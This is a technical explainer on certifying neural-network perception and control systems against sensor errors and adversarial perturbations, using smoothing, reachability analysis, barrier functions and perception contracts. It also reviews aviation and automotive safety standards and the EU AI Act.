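Chiang and colleagues applied the method to three standard object detectors without retraining them. A detector marks each object with a box, and the method bounds each of the box's four coordinates separately. Because the number and order of the boxes can change from one noisy copy to the next, the program sorts the boxes and groups them by label or location before it takes medians. A landing system could bound the corners of a runway similarly.

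Smoothing can also make a controller worse. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated quadrotor that could pass an obstacle on either side. Averaging "go left" and "go right" sends it straight into the obstacle. In one set of 100 flights, the quadrotor crashed 36 times with the original controller and 41 times with a version that averaged the controller's outputs after removing outliers. It crashed 10 times with the paper's method, which sorts the noisy outputs into clusters, smooths each cluster separately and picks one with probability proportional to its size. The guarantee covers the controller's output at each step, not the whole flight.

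Interval bounds, CROWN and Lipschitz constants need no adaptation for real-valued outputs, because they already limit how far each output can move. The limit is in the same units as the output, such as metres.

### A stable estimate can still be wrong

As with class labels, a certificate for an estimate shows only that it is stable. The certificate in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), for example, is centred on the model's own prediction, which may be wrong before anyone attacks it. The designer therefore needs a bound on the total error:

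error under attack ≤ error on the clean image + largest shift an attack can cause.

If the clean estimate is within 0.2 metres of the truth and no allowed change can shift it by more than 0.1 metres, then the perception error is at most ε = 0.3 metres. When the system uses smoothing, the clean error must be the error of the smoothed estimate.

Some methods certify accuracy directly by comparing the output with the truth. Chiang and colleagues call a predicted box certifiably correct only if it overlaps the true box enough in the worst case, which they find by trying all 16 combinations of the highest and lowest values of its coordinates. *TrajRS* (2026) smooths the yes-or-no question of whether a pedestrian's predicted path lies within a safe distance of the true one. Both methods need the true answer, which a vehicle in use does not have, so they can show how often a system is accurate on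 recorded data but cannot certify its accuracy on a new frame.

A bound on the clean error is harder to prove because nobody can list every image a camera might capture from a given position. Designers therefore usually measure this error on test images and assume it stays within the same limits in use.

### A worked example

Let x(k) be a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane at step k. Without steering, this distance would grow by a tenth at each step. The controller steers back by 0.3 times the estimated distance, and the estimate contains an error e(k):

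x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) − 0.3(x(k) + e(k)) = 0.8x(k) − 0.3e(k).

Each step removes a fifth of the existing distance and adds at most 0.3ε. Earlier errors fade in the same way, so together they contribute at most

0.3ε · (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 1.5ε.

With an error bound of 0.3 metres, the vehicle settles within 0.45 metres of the centre, which meets a safety margin of 0.5 metres. With a bound of 0.4 metres, it may be as far as 0.6 metres from the centre, which exceeds the margin.

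The second result reflects a real danger, not just a loose bound. If an attacker makes every estimate 0.4 metres too low, a vehicle that starts at the centre passes 0.5 metres at the ninth step. Testing with random errors would probably miss this, because independent errors spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4 metres largely cancel out, leaving a typical deviation of only about 0.12 metres.

Safety also depends on the starting state. When ε = 0.3, a vehicle that starts within 0.5 metres of the centre stays within 0.5 metres. If it starts 2 metres away, it may need 16 steps to get within 0.5 metres, and the designer has to show that it can't hit anything during those steps.

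The bound must also hold for every frame. If one estimate is wrong by 3 metres, a vehicle that had settled within 0.45 metres of the centre could end up 1.26 metres from it at the next step.

The tolerable error depends on the controller as well as the network. If the controller steers back by 1.1 times the estimated distance instead of 0.3 times, the vehicle stays within 1.1ε after the first step, and an error of 0.4 metres becomes acceptable. If it steers back by 1.8 times the estimate, it overcorrects, and the vehicle may end up as far as 6ε from the centre.

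### Following every possible state

*Reachability analysis* extends this reasoning to more complicated systems. It starts from a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach next, given any perception error up to ε. Repeating this gives a set for each later step. The system is safe over the period analysed if none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

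The exact reachable set usually has a complicated shape, so most programs enclose it in a simpler one, such as a box. The box includes states that the system can't reach, and the program computes the next step from the whole box. Suppose the motion rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at every step. The true set never grows, but each new box is about 1.4 times as wide as the last, and after ten steps it is 32 times as wide as the original.

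Estornell and colleagues applied reachability analysis to controllers that choose actions directly from images. Each step of their analysis works as follows:

1. Start with a range of physical states, such as a robot arm's angle of between 45 and 50 degrees.
2. Calculate bounds on each pixel of the image that the camera could see from any of those states.
3. Use CROWN to pass the pixel bounds through the neural network, which gives a range of possible actions.
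4. Apply the equations of motion to the ranges of states and actions, which gives the range of next states.

The tests used Cartpole, a pendulum and Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. The controllers were six-layer networks that took colour images of up to 100×100 pixels (30,000 input values). The analysis gave useful bounds for several steps ahead. For Cartpole and Acrobot, earlier methods could not produce such bounds for even one step under this kind of image change.

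The bounds became looser at each step, especially for Acrobot's second link. At the largest image size, calculating the pixel bounds for one step took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 seconds for Acrobot, so the method is for use before deployment. The method also covers the error on clean images, because the program derives every image from the physical state. This requires an exact model of the scene, which is available in a simulator but rarely on a real road.

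### Working backwards from a crash

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents RoVer-CoRe, a method that divides the space of states into a fine grid instead of enclosing the states in boxes. It calculates a safety value for each grid point, which is the smallest distance from danger that the system would reach if every perception error were as harmful as possible. The calculation starts at the end of the run, where the value is the current distance from danger, and works backwards. A state is safe if its value is positive.

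They replace the camera and network with a simple assumption, that the estimated state equals the true state plus a bounded error. Their main example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second. A network estimates its distance from the runway's centre line and its heading from the images of a camera on the wing. The controller turns the aircraft at a rate of

tan(−0.013 · estimated distance − 0.44 · estimated heading).

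The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 20 seconds. Its state has three variables, and a grid with about a million points took at most two seconds to solve. Adding three variables at the same resolution would multiply the number of points by a million, so the method suits only systems with few state variables.

Lin and colleagues took the error bounds from tests on simulated runway images. With bounds wide enough to cover 99.68 per cent of the test errors, the controller kept the aircraft safe, given its starting position. At 99.7 per cent, it no longer did, but controllers with different steering constants did.

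Even with 99.68 per cent coverage per frame, the safety proof may not apply to most runs. A 20-second run at 20 frames a second has 400 frames. If errors were independent from frame to frame, all 400 would fall within the bounds in only 28 per cent of runs. The aircraft may well be safe in the other runs, since one bad frame often does no harm.

In a second example, a rover drives in the dark, and the error in its position estimate grows until it turns on its headlights. The rover's controller is a neural network, so Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, to bound its output for all possible estimation errors. They also ran 10,000 simulations from each grid point with random errors, using the grid-based controller that the network had learned to imitate. These simulations missed many states from which the worst errors would cause a collision.

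NNV, a tool that encloses the states in simple shapes, produced a set of possibly unsafe states 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's on a simplified version of the rover. A vehicle checked with NNV would have to avoid many states that are safe.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Other proofs use a *Lyapunov function* V instead of following the states step by step. Like height above the bottom of a valley, V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers V, the system moves towards the target.

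Perception errors usually prevent the system from settling exactly at the target, so the designer proves a weaker condition. Whenever V is above some level c, V must fall at the next step for every error up to ε, and once it is at or below c, it must stay there. In the lane example, V can be the distance |x|, which falls whenever it is greater than 1.5ε, so c = 1.5ε.

The condition can be checked for a neural controller as well. Let y = x + e be the estimated distance, and let the steering come from a small network with two ReLUs:

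u = 0.3 · (ReLU(y + 1) − ReLU(y − 1) − 1).

This network steers back by 0.3y, as before, but never by more than 0.3 metres per step. With ε = 0.3, branch and bound splits the problem where a ReLU switches:

- For x between 0.45 and 1.3 metres, the vehicle drifts outwards by 0.1x and the network corrects by at least 0.3(x − 0.3). The correction is larger, so the distance falls.
- For x between 1.3 and 3 metres, the network corrects by the full 0.3 metres, and the drift is less than that.
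- At 3 metres, drift and correction are equal. Beyond that point the vehicle moves away from the lane whatever the camera reports.

By symmetry, the same holds on the other side of the lane, so the Lyapunov proof covers starting positions less than 3 metres from the centre. Larger networks and more state variables require a verifier to prove the same inequality.

A *barrier function* h proves only that the system stays safe, without requiring it to approach a target. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The condition is

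h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x(k)),

for some fixed γ between 0 and 1 and every error up to ε. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. The safe set is then *forward invariant*, which means that the system never leaves it. In the first lane example, take h = 0.5 − |x| and γ = 0.2. The condition then holds for every error bound up to one third of a metre. This agrees with the earlier result, since 1.5 × 0.33 = 0.5.

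A designer can also use a barrier function to choose actions while the system is running. Lin and colleagues describe *measurement-robust* barrier functions, which require each action to be safe for every state consistent with the estimate. If the error bound is too large, there may be no such action. Suppose the estimate in the lane example is 0 and ε is 0.46 metres. The vehicle may be 0.46 metres to the left or to the right, and without steering it would drift to 0.506 metres in either case. Steering in either direction would move it further out if it is already on that side.

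A smoothing certificate for a whole run is weaker than a proof that the physical system is forward invariant. Khilji and colleagues note that their certificate bounds the probability of an event during the run but does not establish forward invariance.

### Planning with room for error

The methods so far check a controller that already exists. *VISION-SLS*, by Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), plans the route and the steering corrections together, so that the route leaves enough room for perception errors. It works in three stages:

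1. A large pretrained image network, followed by a small trained one, reduces each camera image to a few numbers that are useful for control.
2. On a set of calibration images, the program measures how far these numbers are from the values expected for the true state. It then fits an error bound that can be larger in some places than in others, such as where something blocks the camera's view.
3. The planner adds up the greatest effect that every earlier disturbance and perception error could have on the current state. The planned route has to stay at least that far from every obstacle.

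For the lane example, the sum in stage 3 is the same series as before, so the planned route would have to stay at least 1.5ε from the edge of the safe area. Because the error bound varies with position, the planner also tends to choose routes where the camera has a clear view. In a simulated car park, its route went around an area almost completely hidden from the overhead camera.

The table gives the share of 750 simulated runs in which each system broke a safety limit. The second controller plans as if its observations were perfect. The third seeks places with a good view but adds no safety margin for errors. The two camera systems used images of 512×512 pixels, or about 786,000 input values.

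| System | State variables | Sensor | VISION-SLS | Assumes perfect observations | No room for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | Overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Quadrotor | 10 | On-board camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid robot | 59 | Joint angles and body pose, no camera | 0% | 0% | 98.0% |

VISION-SLS handles far more state variables than a grid could. But its theorem rules out violations when its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed in the car runs that broke a limit. The perception bound is the most likely one. It held for 91.4 per cent of new test states after calibration on 50 images and 99 per cent after calibration on 500 or more.

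Leeman and colleagues mention that neural network verifiers could provide rigorous bounds instead, but say that these usually make the planner too cautious. They also ran a wheeled robot through an office three times without a violation. This shows that the method runs on real hardware, but three runs are too few to estimate its failure rate well, because even a robot that failed in 63 per cent of runs would complete three in a row about one time in twenty.

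### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* divides the proof between the people who build the perception system and those who build the controller. For each true state x, the contract M(x) lists the observations that the perception system may report. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions:

- *Conformance*: in every state and environment covered, the perception system reports an observation in M(x).
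- *Correctness*: whichever observation in M(x) the controller receives, it keeps the system in a chosen set of safe states.

In the lane example, M(x) could be the set of all estimates within 0.3 metres of x. The barrier function already proves correctness for this contract. Conformance requires the network's total error to be at most 0.3 metres.

The true state of a vehicle in use is unknown, so Miao and colleagues apply the contract in reverse. A second network infers a set of states that could have produced each observation, and the controller acts as if the vehicle were in the most dangerous of them. For example, if the car in front could be anywhere from 12 to 20 metres away, the controller brakes as if it were 12 metres away.

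They tested this in a driving simulator with a cruise control system that had to follow its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the vehicle was safe in all 54. With the real perception networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. The correction prevented 33 of the 45 failures and increased driving time by an average of only 2.8 per cent.

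In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was at some point outside the inferred set. This violated the theorem's conformance assumption, so the failures do not disprove the theorem. On separate test data, the inferred set contained the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns the set from data faces the same problem.

### When a certified radius is useful for control

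RoVer-CoRe's taxiing example, VISION-SLS and the cruise control system all rely on measured perception errors. A certified radius could replace part of this measurement if four conditions hold:

- The certified set contains the disturbances that the sensor will actually meet.
- The certificate limits the output in units that matter to the controller, and the designer also has a bound on the clean error.
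- The controller can tolerate the total error in every state that the system might reach.
- The certificate holds at every step of the run, or a safe fallback takes over when it does not.

ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, comes close to meeting these conditions. Its networks have five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Sensor specifications can give an error limit for each input, and the networks are small enough for complete verification. The output is one of five advisories, so if the certificate shows that errors within those limits can't change the advisory, they have no effect at that step.

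A certificate that a collision-avoidance advisory stays constant under small sensor errors cannot hold everywhere. The system has to switch from "no turn" to "turn left" at some point, and close to that point a tiny error can change the advisory. A proof that required a constant advisory would fail even for a sensible controller. Reachability analysis can follow both advisories wherever both are possible and check that the aircraft stay apart in either case. This requires a model of how quickly the pilot responds and how the other aircraft may move. If the aircraft approach each other at 200 metres a second, a one-second delay caused by sensor errors brings them 200 metres closer before the turn begins.

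A camera-guided vehicle is much further from meeting the conditions. A certificate for a small ball of pixel perturbations does not cover fog or a change of viewpoint, and the error on unperturbed images is known only from tests.

Even for digital tampering, the radius may be tiny. In the lane example, the controller tolerates a total error of 0.33 metres, so a clean error of up to 0.2 metres leaves only 0.13 metres for an attack to shift the estimate. Suppose the estimates from the noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A change of length r can then move their median by up to 0.5 · r/σ. With σ = 0.25, the largest tolerable r is about 0.067. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, that is less than a twentieth of a brightness step per value.

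The designer can enlarge this radius by reducing the clean error, training the network to give more consistent estimates under noise, or building a more tolerant controller. Certifying the network for a range of camera angles or another physical disturbance may help more.

### What adversarial training can add

Adversarial training can reduce the largest error that testers find. If it lowers the measured error in the lane example from 0.4 to 0.3 metres, the calculated deviation falls from 0.6 to 0.45 metres, which is within the safety margin. The rest of the proof is unaffected, but the result now depends on the assumption that no untried attack can cause an error above 0.3 metres.

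The attacks used in training are also a good way to test a perception contract or a calibrated error bound. In the lane example, the most harmful attack pushes every estimate in the same direction, so testers should attack sequences of frames as well as single images.

Adversarial training sometimes also makes a network easier to verify. Networks trained with stronger attacks tend to have tighter interval bounds, and a tighter bound on the controller's output leads to a smaller reachable set at every step. The controller's behaviour may matter too. Estornell and colleagues found looser bounds for controllers that used larger images, and suggest that these controllers may have learned less predictable strategies. Training that discourages abrupt changes of action could help, but the designer still has to run the verifier to check.

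## What do safety standards and regulators accept as evidence?

Safety standards and regulators accept formal proofs, statistical tests and ordinary testing as evidence of robustness. No aviation or road-vehicle standard appears to set a minimum certified radius or to rank certification above adversarial training. The developer usually has to define the disturbances, choose the methods and justify both.

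### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs in the EU. Its main document on machine learning is a concept paper, now in its second issue (March 2024). The paper covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with a person as a team (Level 2). EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA may still refer to it in the requirements for a particular aircraft project.

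The paper's central idea is *learning assurance*, which means evidence that training has produced a network that behaves as intended. Its objectives include the stability of the trained network. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, explains that in aviation *stability* concerns small changes around known inputs, including adversarial ones, while *robustness* concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. A certified radius is therefore evidence of stability in the aviation sense. A landing network could have a certificate for every test image and still fail when the sun is at the lowest angle its specification allows.

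*Formal methods* are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a specification, and they include the verifiers described earlier. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite EASA's first concept paper among the guidelines that advocate formal methods for showing compliance. However, EASA does not tell manufacturers which tools to use.

Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in NPA 2025-07. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed NPA 2025-07 together with a proposed third issue of the concept paper. When it opened the consultation, EASA announced that the third issue would add reinforcement learning,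 the method behind most of the learned policies discussed earlier.

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are also writing an industry standard called ARP6983 or ED-324. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe three limits on the first issue:

- It covers only supervised learning, with all training finished before use. Reinforcement learning will have to wait for a second issue.
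- It covers functions up to level C on aviation's scale of design assurance, which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety.
- It leaves out information security.

A developer could not use this issue of the standard for a landing system whose failure might destroy the aircraft. It also does not cover deliberate attacks, because security is out of scope. The slides gave June 2026 as the publication target, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave the end of 2026. Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a keynote talk at a 2026 conference, still described the standard as under development.

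### The ForMuLA study

EASA and Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on a real aviation neural network in the ForMuLA project (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). They published the results in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error does not immediately affect a flight.

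Collins also entered this application in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists three convolutional networks, which differ in number of filters and input size, and three kinds of property to prove. The same benchmark appears in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

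Cofer's outline of ForMuLA lists the following checks:

1. The team checked the quality of the data, partly with statistical methods.
2. They verified stability and robustness. A stability property might state, for example, that errors of up to 2 per cent in the sensor readings shift the estimate by at most 10 hours.
3. They verified *monotonicity*, which means that the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. A bearing that vibrates more, for instance, should not receive a longer estimated life.
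4. They assessed how well the tools coped with larger problems.

A monotonicity check can reveal errors that a stability check misses. Suppose that raising the vibration reading slightly lengthens the estimate from 200 to 203 hours. The change is within the 10-hour stability limit, but the network has learned the wrong relationship. To prove monotonicity over a box of inputs, a verifier can bound the slope of the network's output. If the slope is between −40 and −5 hours per unit of vibration throughout the box, more vibration always shortens the estimate there.

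EASA concluded that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its main objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. Its summary does not include how many properties the tools proved, and the project recommended no particular tool. The study is good evidence that formal methods can contribute to an approval, but it concerned a maintenance aid, not a network that controls an aircraft.

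Cofer describes a second case, closer to aircraft control, in which researchers used the Marabou verifier to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it unintentionally failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

He proposed two ways to start using neural networks in aircraft. For functions whose failure would have only a minor effect, ordinary testing against the requirements could be enough. More critical functions could use small networks that take a few sensor readings as inputs, supported by formal proofs, other mathematical arguments or extremely dense testing. He thought complex networks, such as those that process images, could not yet meet the objectives for critical functions. This is an engineer's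 proposal from 2023, not a rule, but it is consistent with ForMuLA's finding about large inputs.

### Road vehicles

The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full International Standard needs. Carmakers do not have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

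ISO explains that it cannot set detailed requirements for an acceptable level of risk because applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Each developer must instead build an *assurance argument*, a structured case that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe enough. The argument can combine numerical targets with qualitative reasons. The specification has separate clauses on testing, safety analysis and monitoring after release.

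A certificate could support one claim in such an argument, for example that no sticker of a certain size can hide a stop sign at a given distance. Adversarial training would be a design measure, and the developer would need test results to show how well it worked and an explanation of why the stickers or attacks tested are the relevant ones.

### General standards for neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029-2, a voluntary international standard published in August 2023, covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks in any industry. It distinguishes between demonstrating robustness, which can be done with statistics, and proving it, which requires formal analysis (ISO, 2023).

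Under this standard, a developer describes the intended inputs by clearly defined attributes, such as the size of a face in an image. To assess stability, the developer can either check whether the output stays within a limit over a given set of inputs, as a verifier does at a fixed radius, or look for the largest set over which the output is stable. ISO also warns that a guarantee around one test input does not extend to other inputs.

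ISO/IEC 24029-3, a companion document on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025. One of its methods estimates the probability that a random disturbance causes a failure. ISO (2025) requires the developer to choose and justify a limit on this probability before the test, and notes that such methods are not sound. For a limit of one in a million, about three million random samples without a failure are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the limit is met. Such a result is useful evidence about random sensor noise but weak evidence about a deliberate attacker.

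### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Developers may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe systems. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, explicitly including adversarial examples. The article doesn't set a numerical level of robustness or prescribe a way to prove it, so a developer could use adversarial training, certification or both.

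An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Aircraft and motor vehicles fall mainly under their own sector laws, so Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply to them directly. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA's NPA 2025-07 is a step in this process for aviation.

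| Document | Latest status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Published March 2024, third issue proposed | Guidance that EASA may use in a project |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed November 2025 | None yet |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, with publication planned for 2026 | None yet |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published August 2023 | Voluntary |
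| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft of December 2025 | None yet |
| AI Act, Article 15 | In force, high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Binding, but indirect for aircraft and motor vehicles |

### From a certified radius to a failure rate

Aviation safety targets are often failure rates per flight hour. For large aeroplanes, the usual limits are 10⁻⁵ for a failure with major effects, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. A certified radius applies to one input and does not measure how often the aircraft will meet that input or a disturbance larger than the radius.

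Testing alone can rarely show that a system meets the stricter targets. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95 per cent confidence, a developer must run the system for about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous operation. A rate of 10⁻⁹ would take about 340,000 years. Proofs are attractive because they can replace some of this testing.

The developer first has to extend the proof from single inputs to the whole operating range. Suppose a network has five inputs, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and a verifier can prove the required property within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.025. Each proof covers a box 0.05 wide, so 20 boxes cover the range of one input and 3.2 million cover all combinations of the five. At a tenth of a second per box, checking them all takes under four days. This approach would suit ACAS Xu, which also has five inputs. For a camera image with 150,528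 values, the same method would need 20¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes.

Engineers must then include the proof in a calculation for the whole system. NASA (2024) discusses the evidence needed for learned components in aircraft, including coverage of the inputs, formal methods and the network's implementation. The table shows how engineers could combine such evidence for an imaginary system with a fallback. Where a row multiplies two numbers, the first is an event's hourly rate and the second is the probability that the event leads to a dangerous failure.

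| Cause of failure | Example rate per hour | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance outside the certified set | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ | Field data on the size and frequency of disturbances |
| No certificate, and the fallback fails | 10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶ | Coverage of the operating range, tests of the fallback |
| Stable but wrong output | 10⁻⁷ | Proof of correct behaviour, or representative test data |
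| False certificate, or a fault in the installed software | 10⁻⁷ | Checks of the verifier and the installed program |
| Sensor or computer breakdown | 10⁻⁷ | Hardware reliability data |

The total is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which meets the target for major failures but is 23 times the target for hazardous ones. Certifying a larger radius would reduce the first row, but fewer inputs would have a certificate, so the second row would grow. Even if the first row fell to zero and nothing else changed, the total would still be 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

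The second number in each product also has to reflect the conditions in which the event happens. Fog may remove the certificate and block the fallback camera's view at the same time. A fallback that fails once in 100,000 uses in clear weather could then fail nearly every time it is needed.

Engineers often convert a network to less precise numbers so that it runs faster on the aircraft's or vehicle's computer, but a certificate for the original network does not automatically cover the converted one. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 recommends statistical tests of such changes. To keep a formal guarantee, the developer would have to verify the converted network or prove a limit on how far its outputs can differ from the original's. If the installed computer is too slow to finish the votes for randomised smoothing in time, the missing certificates count towards the second row of the table.

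Deliberate attacks do not fit this calculation well, because they have no natural rate. An attacker who finds a change that works can repeat it on every flight, so a failure that random noise would cause once in a billion hours could happen whenever the attacker chooses. The developer should therefore assume that an attack will happen and show that the system remains safe, by proof where possible and otherwise by testing it against the strongest attacks available.
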